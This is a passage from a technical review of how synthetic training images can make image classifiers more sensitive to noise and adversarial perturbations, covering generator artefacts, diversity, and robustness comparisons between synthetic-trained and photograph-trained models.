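Stevinson and colleagues trained their small networks on data in which every input value was genuine evidence for one of the classes, so there was no artefact to learn. PGD could still flip the networks' answers. A successful worst-case perturbation is therefore poor evidence of an artefact unless something else, such as an intervention on a named feature, also suggests one.

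## How synthetic training data can make a model more sensitive

Networks have weak directions whether they are trained on recorded or synthetic data. If synthetic data makes them more sensitive, it must differ from recorded data in a way that training turns into sensitivity. This could plausibly happen in four ways, each with premises that a tester can check.

| Route | What has to be true | What would count against it |
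|---|---|---|
| Missing nuisance variation | Real inputs vary in a way that the generator leaves out, and the perturbation moves inputs in that way | The model stays just as sensitive after developers add the variation to the generator |
| A generator trace that goes with the label | The generator leaves a trace, the trace helps to predict the label in the training set, and the network uses it | The trace is equally common in every class and subgroup, or removing it from test inputs leaves the answers unchanged |
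| Low diversity | The generated examples cover only a small part of each real class, so training does not settle how the model treats the rest | Sensitivity stays the same when the generated examples cover more of the class |
| Wrong detail | The generator gets details wrong that separate the real classes, so the network relies on fewer or weaker cues | Sensitivity is no higher for the classes whose details are wrong |

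Photographs can have some of the same faults as synthetic images. A collection taken with a single camera, for example, also lacks variation. The sensitivity of a model trained on synthetic images is therefore evidence against synthetic data only if a model trained on comparable photographs is less sensitive.

### Missing nuisance variation

Nuisance variation is any difference between inputs that does not change the correct answer, such as lighting, sensor noise or the spacing of letters. A renderer or simulator produces only the variation that someone has written into it.

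A linear model shows what can happen in directions that the training data doesn't cover. Its score is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and each training step adds or subtracts multiples of the training inputs from w. If no training input has any component along some direction v, training never changes the part of w along v, which keeps its random starting value. That value doesn't affect the score of any training input, but noise in a test input does have a component along v, so it adds a random amount to the score. The same argument applies to the first layer of a deep network. Weight decay weakens the effect by shrinking all the weights.

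Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, ran into this problem with captchas, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to show that they are human. They wrote programs to imitate seven styles of captcha, with random letters, spacing and distortion, and trained a separate network on each style. The networks correctly read between 91.0% and 99.9% of new captchas from the same programs, with 93.6% for the Wikipedia style and 91.0% for the Facebook style. But the Wikipedia and Facebook networks read practically none of the 500 real captchas that Le and colleagues collected from each site.

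Barely visible changes to the synthetic pictures sharply lowered the Wikipedia network's score. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 on each pixel, about 2% of the usual 0–255 range, cut it from 93.6% to 24.0%. Changing the letter spacing by one pixel cut it to 65.2%.

Le and colleagues then rewrote the generator to stretch and bend the pictures more than is seen in real captchas. Networks trained on its output could read the altered captchas, along with 81% of the real ones from Wikipedia and 42% of those from Facebook. This result is expected if the sensitivity came from variation missing in the training data. More data from the old generator would probably not have helped, since it could already supply as many new pictures as training needed.

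The "real" captchas in this experiment were also generated by a computer program, so the failure came from a mismatch between two programs, not from cameras. Le and colleagues did not train a network on the real captchas, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a network would have handled the noise better.

They explain the failure with Bayesian statistics. A network trained on a generator's output learns which letters most probably produced a picture, assuming that this generator drew it. In their simplified example, the generator draws a hidden value x from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, then adds noise from another bell curve, with variance 1, to get the observation y. The best estimate of x is then ⅔y. If the real values of x have mean 8 and variance 1, the best estimate for an observation of 8 is 8, but the rule learned from the generator gives 5.3. A network may do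 even worse than that rule, because the generator's observations have a standard deviation of only 1.7, so the training data almost certainly included no value as large as 8.

### Why an autoencoder loses sensor noise

Some variation disappears because of how image generators work. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate a compressed code and then turn it into a picture. The code comes from an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses pictures and a decoder network rebuilds them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position, so a 512 × 512 colour picture with 786,432 values becomes a code with 16,384, a 48th as many.

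Many slightly different pictures must therefore share almost the same code, but the decoder can return only one picture for each. Suppose a pixel has the value 105 in half of the pictures that share a code and 95 in the other half. If the decoder returns 100, the squared error is always 25. If it returns 105, the error is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50. In general, for a code z and any answer c,

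E[(x − c)² | z] = Var(x | z) + (E[x | z] − c)²

The error is smallest when c is the average, E[x | z]. A decoder trained on squared error therefore returns roughly the average of the pictures that share a code, and random noise largely cancels out in an average.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, extend this argument to frequencies. They treat a photograph x as a scene s plus sensor noise n, and use the law of total variance:

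Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

Var(E[x | z]) is the variance that remains in the decoded pictures, and E[Var(x | z)] is the variance that decoding removes. If the code records the scene but nothing about the noise, all of the noise is in the part that decoding removes. The same split holds for each wave in the Fourier transform, so at high frequencies

power of the decoded picture ≤ power of the original

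and the shortfall is the power of the noise. Photographs are weakest at high frequencies, so the loss is most noticeable there.

The proof assumes that squared error dominates the autoencoder's training and that the code is approximately independent of the noise. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Modern autoencoders also train with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures by the features another network extracts from them, and an adversarial loss, which rewards pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An adversarial loss could reward a decoder for generating new noise. Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an empirical assumption. They still expect the autoencoder to remove noise, because perceptual features are mostly insensitive to sensor noise and the code is too small to record it.

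*Order within Chaos* (2026) has a similar proof about differences between neighbouring pixels, in which the autoencoder shrinks the noise's contribution by a constant factor. But the proof assumes that autoencoders smooth out small local changes, so it adds little independent support.

Nebioglu and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder without generating anything. Reconstruction errors were larger for photographs with more high-frequency content, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was almost the same for the newer generators SDXL and FLUX.1. High-frequency content includes real texture as well as noise, so the correlation does not show how much of each was lost. They also studied photographs in which software had regenerated one region. Outside that region, the autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the change in the spectrum. This figure does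 not apply to fully generated pictures, where the diffusion process creates all of the code that the autoencoder decodes.

If the argument is right, a network trained on decoded pictures sees very little sensor noise, and the missing-variation route applies. But generated pictures are not simply smoother than photographs:

- *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the power of real photographs keeps falling as frequency rises, while that of generated pictures and autoencoder copies turns up again at the very highest frequencies.
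- In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), scientific pictures from the generator Nano Banana Pro had more high-frequency energy than real ones, which may partly reflect their crisp textbook style.
- *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) found that most spectral features of diffusion pictures closely matched those of the training data, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The exceptions were some high-frequency features.

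A decoder can remove camera noise and add its own energy at similar frequencies, so a tester should measure the spectrum of the actual training images.

### Traces from upsampling

Much of the energy that generators add comes from upsampling, which repeatedly enlarges a small grid into a full picture. One way to double a row of pixels is to insert a zero between neighbouring pixels and then smooth the result. The zeros create an equally strong copy of every wave at another frequency, which the smoothing has to remove.

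A wave that repeats every 10 pixels in the enlarged row has a ghost that repeats every 2.5 pixels. Copying each pixel twice is the same as smoothing the zero-filled row with the weights [1, 1], and it leaves the ghost with 32% of the wave's strength. Smoothing the copied row again with the weights [1, 2, 1] reduces this to 3.4%, or to 0.4% with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] instead. For a wave of f cycles per pixel, the three ratios are tan(πf), tan³(πf) and tan⁵(πf).

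In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tried these three methods in StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), retraining it on bedroom photographs for each one. The wider the smoothing, the weaker the traces, as the calculation predicts. The researchers also averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures from each of four GANs and found that grid-like patterns were common.

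Diffusion models leave traces too. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) examined latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarge the latent code by different factors. A factor of 4 gave peaks in the spectrum at multiples of ¼ cycle per pixel, and a factor of 8 gave peaks at multiples of ⅛. A decoder that treats pixels slightly differently according to their position in each 8 × 8 block would produce the peaks at multiples of ⅛, because a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels contains only waves at those frequencies.

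Diffusion models do not always copy JPEG traces from their training photographs. In the same study, two models trained on bedroom photographs, which were all JPEGs at quality 75, reproduced the JPEG grid. Two models of the same kinds trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible on average, did not.

In 2023, Corvi and colleagues found artefacts in every generator they tested. But upsampling doesn't have to leave strong traces. StyleGAN3, which was designed to prevent this type of error, matched real spectra better than most. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also cites work in which a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer made the traces disappear.

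*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) found that recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, still leave spectral peaks in uncompressed pictures. A simple detector that used only these peaks lost most of its ability to find generated pictures when the peaks were erased. Only one of five neural detectors lost half or more of its detection rate on average, so most of them must also use other evidence.

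Chen, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Mi-Ripple*, looked for a regular lattice in pictures from OpenAI's recent image models. All 43 pictures from one access route had it. From another route, none of the 20 pictures at 1280 × 720 had it, but all 6 at 1536 × 1024 did. Chen and colleagues point out that resizing or watermarking could produce the same pattern. Whatever its source, the lattice gets into training data made from these pictures, but a tester cannot predict from the model's name whether it will be there.

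Some traces are specific to one version of a decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) passes a picture through an autoencoder and measures how much it changes, since a picture that has already been through the same decoder should hardly change. With the exact decoder, this test caught 94–100% of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false-alarm rate, but with nearly identical decoders it caught only 7–42%.

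Routine processing can hide such traces, as in the earlier example of Stable Diffusion 2. Pandey trained detectors to recognise autoencoder traces, and resizing and re-saving a picture once, or blurring it mildly, lowered their detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points. Developers often shrink generated pictures before training on them, so the traces in the training data may be much weaker than those in the original files.

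### When a trace predicts the label

A trace that appears equally in every class does not help a network tell the classes apart, so the network may not learn to use it. This is the main objection to the idea that traces in synthetic data make a model more sensitive. In *Frankenstein*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) created synthetic people by pasting one person's eyes, nose or mouth onto another person's face, which left hard edges around the pasted parts. They argue that the network learns to ignore these edges because every synthetic face has them, so they do not help to identify anyone. They add that mismatched parts can be useful, since a mouth lit from the wrong side, for example, teaches the network to recognise mouths under different lighting.

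They turned about 10,000 photographs into 1.5 million training pictures, and the network's score on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person rose from 78.97% to 95.77%. The artefacts did not prevent useful learning.

But a network that has no reason to use a pattern has not necessarily learned to ignore it. Suppose every training picture contains the same faint pattern c. A linear model's score is

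w·(x + c) + b = w·x + (w·c + b)

Training can adjust b to cancel out w·c, however large it is. On a picture without the pattern, the model's score then shifts by −w·c. To learn to ignore the pattern, the model needs training pictures both with and without it. A trace that every training picture shares can therefore make a model sensitive in the same way as missing variation, even though the trace is not a shortcut. The shift must have been fairly harmless for Hu and colleagues' network, since it did well on ordinary photographs.

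The objection fails completely if only some of the classes include generated pictures. A factory with few photographs of cracked parts might add generated pictures of them but use only photographs of sound parts. The generator's trace would then be a nearly perfect sign of a crack. Pandey's results suggest a subtler case, in which a developer generates pictures of one class before a decoder update and pictures of another class after it.

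Balancing the classes does not always help. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, consider photographs in which landbirds are mostly on land and waterbirds mostly on water. To stop a network from classifying the birds by their background, a developer adds generated pictures of the rare combinations. With made-up numbers, the training set might look like this.

| Group | Photographs | Generated pictures | Total |
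|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The background alone now gives the right label only half the time, as does the generator's trace alone. But a network can combine them by predicting the bird that matches the background in photographs and the opposite in generated pictures. This rule labels 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures correctly, or 97.4%, without using any information about the bird. The background alone gave the right label for 95% of the photographs before the developer added the generated pictures, so the attempted repair has created a more accurate shortcut. On new photographs, where the trace is absent, this network would call every landbird on water a waterbird.

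Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic pictures can never entirely remove this kind of dependence, because the original photographs remain unchanged and the background still predicts the bird in them. The theorem describes the statistics of the training set. Whether a network uses them depends on how easily it can detect the trace and how hard the birds are to recognise.

The proposed solution is to train the network first on a balanced set of generated pictures and then on photographs, so that it never sees both kinds together. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator, this improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods. The result fits the trace explanation, but finishing the training on photographs alone could also have helped for other reasons.

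### Low diversity

An image generator can produce convincing pictures that are too similar to each other. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open text-to-image models, released between 2022 and 2025, to generate training sets for 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they followed prompts better.

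To find out why, they measured density, which is how many generated pictures lie close to real ones, and coverage, which is the share of real pictures that have a generated one nearby. Detailed prompts improved the classifiers' accuracy, but the generated pictures became more tightly packed, with high density and low coverage. The pictures resembled real ones but left out much of their variety.

Low diversity could increase sensitivity in two ways. If the synthetic pictures of each class form a small cluster, many decision boundaries separate the clusters perfectly. The training data then doesn't determine where the boundary runs among real pictures outside the clusters, so it may pass very close to some of them. A generator that produces too little variation can also make a feature look more reliable than it is. Under the weighting rule in the two-feature example, a feature whose spread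 in the synthetic data is a fifth of its true spread gets 25 times its proper weight, if its mean is correct and the other features keep their true spread.

Low diversity could also make a network less sensitive to noise on generated pictures, because small, widely separated clusters leave room for a boundary that is far from every generated picture. The network might still be fragile on photographs, and a tester who perturbs only generated pictures would miss this. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured accuracy on unperturbed photographs, so their results support the premise of low diversity but don't show how it affects sensitivity.

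### Wrong detail

Image generators also make mistakes. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion images labelled "Airbus A320" often had the wrong number or arrangement of engines or wheels.

If such errors vary from picture to picture, engines stop being a useful sign of the aircraft type, and the network has to rely on the remaining cues. Suppose a class has four independent cues, each with a signal of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. A model that uses all four is right Φ(2) = 97.7% of the time, and a model that uses only one is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. Adding noise of the same size to every cue lowers these figures to 92.1% and 76.0%, a fall of 5.6 percentage points for the first model and 8.1 for the second. If the generator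 makes the same error every time, the network may instead learn to identify the class by that error, which real aircraft will not have.

Generated images seem to be weakest in fine detail. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove texture, generated images came much closer to matching photographs than when the classifiers saw only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Generated images also matched photographs less well in high-frequency detail than in low-frequency structure.

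Geng and colleagues tried to separate the generator's low-level artefacts from its content errors. They started with CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, and real photographs from Stable Diffusion's training set. Training on these photographs had raised CLIP's accuracy at identifying aircraft types from 64.9% to 82.7%, while training on the same number of generated pictures had raised it to 68.7%. They then added the artefacts to the photographs in graded amounts.

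1. Add Gaussian noise to each photograph, with a strength γ between 0 and 1.
2. Have Stable Diffusion remove the noise. The result looks like the original but carries the generator's artefacts, which grow stronger as γ rises.
3. Train CLIP further on the altered photographs, with their original labels.
4. Test it on ordinary photographs.

On aircraft, every dose lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, whose classes are mostly much easier to tell apart, accuracy did not fall significantly until γ reached 0.5. Geng and colleagues tested the trained models only on unperturbed photographs, so the experiment measures accuracy and not sensitivity to noise. They left robustness to later work.

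The smallest doses probably changed the visible content very little. In a similar procedure, *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) regenerated real photographs to increasing degrees. A detector's score rose sharply well before standard measures of image quality showed much damage.

Every class received the same amount of processing, so the artefacts did not predict the label, and a shortcut cannot easily explain the fall in accuracy. The processing may have blurred small details that distinguish one aircraft from another, which would explain why accuracy fell less on ImageNet. It may also have made the training pictures unlike the clean test photographs. Testing on photographs processed the same way would help to separate these explanations, because accuracy should recover if the mismatch caused the fall.

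The content of the images also mattered. At γ = 0.5, the altered aircraft photographs had heavy artefacts but correct engines and wheels, and training on them gave much better results than training on fully generated images. From γ = 0.6, the processing damaged the engines and wheels, but the altered photographs still gave better results. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the altered photographs kept the overall composition of the real ones.

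## Image models trained on generated pictures compared with models trained on photographs

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, examined whether training on generated pictures makes a model more sensitive to perturbations, a question Geng and colleagues had left open. They compared four image models trained on generated pictures with nine trained on photographs. The four lost a larger share of their accuracy than their closest photograph-trained counterparts under both common corruptions and worst-case perturbations. The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured, and the models also differed in ways other than the source of their training pictures.

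### The models and the tests

All thirteen models came from earlier work. They learn in different ways:

- Supervised models learn from pictures with class labels. ResNet50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, learned from the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. SynResNet50 learned from 1.2 million generated pictures and SynViT-B from 16 million.
- Self-supervised models learn from pictures without labels. MOCOv3 learned from ImageNet photographs and SynCLR from 600 million generated pictures, both by giving similar outputs to pictures that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph. MAE learned from ImageNet photographs by filling in hidden patches.
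- Multi-modal models learn to match pictures with captions. CLIP learned from 400 million photographs and SynCLIP from 371 million generated pictures.

The other four models, DeiT-III, Swin, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, also learned from photographs.

Singh and colleagues tested every model on ImageNet photographs with ten common corruptions. Five came from ImageNet-C: shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five came from ImageNet-3DCC, where the effect depends on the distance of each part of the scene: near focus, far focus, fog and two kinds of motion blur.

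| Model | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Average under corruption | Points lost | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1% | 53.0% | 27.2 | 66.1% |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 28.5 | 33.5% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8% | 53.6% | 23.2 | 69.7% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 25.4% | 25.6 | 49.8% |
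| MOCOv3 | 1.2 million photographs | 76.7% | 54.3% | 22.4 | 70.8% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 49.9% | 30.6 | 62.0% |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 68.3% | 45.6% | 22.7 | 66.8% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 31.6 | 42.6% |
| MAE | 1.2 million photographs | 67.6% | 34.5% | 33.1 | 51.0% |

### Recomputing the gap

SynResNet50 and ResNet50 lose almost the same number of percentage points of accuracy when their inputs are perturbed. SynResNet50 looks about twice as fragile when measured by relative accuracy, which is accuracy on perturbed inputs divided by clean accuracy, but most of that difference comes from its low clean accuracy.

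Measuring the loss in percentage points has the opposite bias. Projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers ResNet50's accuracy from 80.1% to 16.7%, a loss of 63.4 points. SynResNet50 starts at only 42.9%, so it could not lose that many.

Comparing odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, avoids both problems. Corruption cuts ResNet50's odds from 4.03 to 1.13, a factor of 3.6, and SynResNet50's from 0.75 to 0.17, a factor of 4.5. The factors are 2.9 and 3.1 for ViT-B and SynViT-B, 2.8 and 4.1 for MOCOv3 and SynCLR, and 2.6 and 4.0 for CLIP and SynCLIP. In every pair, the model trained on generated pictures is more fragile on all of these measures, but the two models in each supervised pair differ much less than their relative accuracies suggest.

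SynCLR is the strongest evidence of the four because it starts 3.8 points above MOCOv3 and ends 4.4 points below it. Its drop is therefore larger in both absolute and relative terms.

The results differ by type of corruption, however. SynCLR averages 40.4% on the five ImageNet-C corruptions, against 50.4% for MOCOv3, but is slightly ahead on the five depth-based ones, at 59.4% against 58.1%. Similarly, SynResNet50 loses 36.4 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 32.0 for ResNet50, but loses slightly fewer than ResNet50 on the depth-based ones.

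SynCLR's shortfall may partly depend on how severe the damage is. Motion blur appears in both ImageNet-C and the depth-based set. The ImageNet-C version lowers SynCLR's score by 43.0 points and MOCOv3's by 28.0, while one of the depth-based versions is milder for both models, lowering their scores by 25.7 and 22.2. The kind of damage may also matter, since shot noise, pixelation and JPEG compression all change fine detail, where generated pictures are weakest.

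### Worst-case perturbations

Singh and colleagues also attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Both attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255, which is one step on the 0–255 scale.

| Model | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Relative accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 27.0% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
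| SynResNet50 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | 27.4% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| SynViT-B | 8.8% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 13.2% | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| SynCLR | 7.3% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| CLIP | 8.8% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| SynCLIP | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| MAE | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Each synthetic model again does worse than its counterpart, but MAE, which was trained on photographs, has the lowest relative accuracy of all thirteen models under both attacks. It also loses more points under corruption than any synthetic model. DeiT-III was trained on the same 1.2 million photographs and kept 42.0% of its accuracy under PGD, compared with 2% for MAE. Training method and network design can therefore change relative accuracy by about 40 points when the training pictures are the same, whereas SynCLR and MOCOv3 differ by about 4 points.

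These attacks probably did not find the worst perturbations. MAE did slightly better against PGD than against FGSM, even though PGD is normally the stronger attack. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) gives an extreme example of how results can depend on the attack. One classifier, built on the internal features of a diffusion model, scored 49% under 20-step PGD but 5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several complementary attacks. Small differences between models that score only 1% or 2% under PGD therefore mean little.

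### What else differed between the models

The paired models differ in training recipe. Singh and colleagues used the models as released by other researchers, who had made their own choices about training length, settings and augmentation (random edits to the training pictures, such as crops and colour changes). ResNet50's score of 80.1% suggests a strong recipe, since the ResNet-50 in Hooker and colleagues' pixel-removal experiment scored 76.68% on clean pictures.

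SynCLR was also trained on 500 times as many pictures as MOCOv3, though this should have helped it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against noise, geometric overlays, style changes and common corruptions. They measured how often a perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong one. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

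SynCLR's training set is 500 times larger, or 2.7 tenfold steps, so on that trend SynCLR should score about 8.5 points higher than MOCOv3. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the models with more data in the sample also tended to be larger, while SynCLR and MOCOv3 use the same network design. Still, the number of pictures cannot explain why SynCLR did worse, and it may have made the gap smaller.

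SynCLR, too, was trained partly on photographs. A self-supervised model produces features rather than class names, so Singh and colleagues added a linear classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They did the same for MOCOv3, so the comparison between those two models is fair. But the labelled photographs help to explain why SynCLR's clean accuracy is almost twice that of SynResNet50, which was trained without any.

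Singh and colleagues suggest that models trained on generated pictures are fragile because those pictures lack the noise, blur and compression found in photographs. This is the missing-variation route from the previous section. The benchmark *LAION-C* was created because large web collections contain so much blur and JPEG damage that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. CLIP's advantage over SynCLIP may therefore come partly from training on the same kinds of damage that the test applies.

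### Mixing photographs back in

A follow-up experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a better-matched comparison than the main tables. It uses CLIP models that Lijie Fan and colleagues trained on photographs, generated pictures or a random mixture of the two, all with the same total number of pictures. The table shows relative accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training pictures | 64 million | 128 million | 256 million | 371 million |
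|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Generated only | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mixture | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The gap remains when the datasets are the same size, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the one between SynResNet50 and ResNet50. The gap also appears in how far accuracy fell from its level on clean images. At 371 million pictures, clean accuracy was 66% for the model trained on photographs and 55% for the one trained on generated pictures, so corruption lowered accuracy by about 32 and 38 points respectively.

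Training on nearly six times as many generated pictures raised relative accuracy only from 0.29 to 0.31, while the same increase in photographs raised it from 0.44 to 0.52.

Adding photographs to the generated pictures closed the gap. Singh and colleagues conclude that a mixture makes models more robust than photographs alone, but on corruption its advantage was at most 0.02 and disappeared at 371 million. On FGSM, the mixture and the photographs both scored 0.12, compared with 0.04 for generated pictures alone. The mixture improved more clearly on photographs alone in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and, at most sizes, in reliance on shape.

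The total stayed fixed, so generated pictures replaced some of the photographs, and this did not harm the model. This fits the missing-variation explanation, since a network may need only some noisy or compressed pictures to learn to ignore noise and compression. It also fits the earlier argument about generator traces, since the network sees pictures with and without those traces.

### The wording of prompts

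The prompts given to the generator also affect the results. For SynViT-B, Singh and colleagues compared models trained on pictures generated from three kinds of prompt: the class name alone, the class name with a descriptive caption, and 80 stock phrases from CLIP, such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the class name. With 16 million pictures, captions gave the best clean accuracy, at 60%, followed by stock phrases at 55% and class names at 51%. But stock phrases gave the best relative accuracy under corruption, at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for captions and 0.42 for class names. FGSM results hardly differed, at 0.17 or 0.18 for all three.

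Singh and colleagues attribute the results to the more varied pictures that more descriptive prompts produce. The captions were the most descriptive prompts, so this explains the clean accuracy better than the corruption results. The corruption results may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI's published list of CLIP phrases includes descriptions of blurry, pixelated and "jpeg corrupted" photos. If the generator followed these even roughly, the training set contained some of the damage used in the test.

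### What did not get worse

The synthetic models did well on several tests that people often use to look for shortcuts.

One test uses about 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model that classifies this picture as a cat is relying on shape. SynCLIP classified pictures by shape more often than any other model, and SynViT-B did so more often than all the other supervised and self-supervised models.

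This preference for shape is surprising because generators leave high-frequency traces, which one might expect to push a network towards texture. Earlier research had also linked a preference for shape with better resistance to corruption, but SynViT-B and SynCLIP were less resistant despite their stronger preference. Singh and colleagues suggest that generated pictures vary a lot in shape but too little in texture, so the network relies on shape. Such a network could still be fragile, since noise and blur can disrupt the features it uses to find an outline.

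The background test pastes the main object of one picture onto the background of another, from either the same class or a different one. The difference in accuracy between the two cases measures how much the model relies on the background.

| Trained on photographs | Background gap | Trained on generated pictures | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.7 points | SynResNet50 | 8.5 points |
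| ViT-B | 7.9 points | SynViT-B | 5.4 points |
| MOCOv3 | 9.5 points | SynCLR | 6.2 points |
| CLIP | 5.9 points | SynCLIP | 5.3 points |

The synthetic model relied less on the background in three of the four pairs. The exception, SynResNet50, is surprising because the prompts for its training images placed each object in a randomly chosen setting, which should have weakened any link between object and background.

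Singh and colleagues also tested objects in unusual circumstances, such as an aeroplane in a forest. When pictures had two unusual attributes, SynResNet50 kept 44.5% of the accuracy it had on ordinary scenes, and ResNet50 kept 38.7%. SynCLR kept 58.4% and MOCOv3 45.0%, although CLIP did better than SynCLIP. The same kind of ratio makes SynResNet50 look very weak under corruption, but it did better than ResNet50 here, so low clean accuracy does not necessarily mean low relative accuracy.

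Models trained on generated pictures handle new backgrounds and contexts about as well as models trained on photographs, but are less robust to changes to the pixels. The supervised models trained on generated pictures were also worse at recognising when a picture belonged to none of their classes.

### Generated pictures in adversarial training

Adding generated pictures to adversarial training also makes classifiers more robust to worst-case perturbations, as Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that by late 2025 all the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, used generated data for this purpose.

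Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, make a like-for-like comparison on ImageNet. They took networks that had already learned general visual features and trained them adversarially on photographs, with or without 4 million generated pictures, limiting perturbations to 4/255 on each pixel value. They then tested the networks using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 2/255 on each pixel value, 4/255 on each pixel value, or a total length of 2.0.

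| Network | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Up to 2/255 per value | Up to 4/255 per value | Total length 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9% | 61.3% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.8% | 63.2% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.7% | 65.7% | 54.9% | 50.8% |

The generated pictures improved accuracy on clean images and resistance to the kind of perturbation used in training, but for ViT-B/16 they reduced resistance to the other kind.

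On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.3% for a network trained without generated pictures, 63.4% with 1 million and 67.3% with 20 million. The networks trained with generated pictures were slightly smaller but trained for longer. Longer training probably accounts for little of the first improvement, because doubling the training length with 1 million pictures added only 0.6 points.

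The improvement in the CIFAR-10 experiments did not depend on new photographs, because the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Adversarial training on a small dataset tends to overfit, so robustness on test pictures starts to fall while the training loss is still decreasing. New examples delay this, even when they are generated by a model trained on the same dataset.

Generated pictures can also improve accuracy on pictures with common corruptions. Siedel and colleagues mixed them with the original training pictures, keeping the number of pictures in each training pass the same. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 48.8% to 52.0% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 24.6% to 33.7% for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. However, the TinyImageNet generator had learned from the larger ImageNet and may have brought in extra information. Random edits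 such as rotations and colour changes raised accuracy more than generated pictures did, to 65.9% for CIFAR-100 and 39.4% for TinyImageNet. Combining the two methods raised it to 67.1% and 45.6%.

They also trained a TinyImageNet network entirely on generated pictures, after giving many of them the textures of paintings. It almost matched the clean accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the original pictures and was more robust to corruption. This shows that a network can learn from generated pictures alone without being unusually fragile. It does not show that generated pictures are better, because the ordinary network's training pictures were not given painting textures.

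### Traffic signs on difficult backgrounds

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, trained a classifier of German traffic signs from just 43 drawings, one for each type of sign. Their program did the following at each step:

1. Distort the drawing of a sign, for example by tilting it or changing its brightness.
2. Paste it onto a background. This is often an earlier training picture, so the new sign partly covers another sign with its own label.
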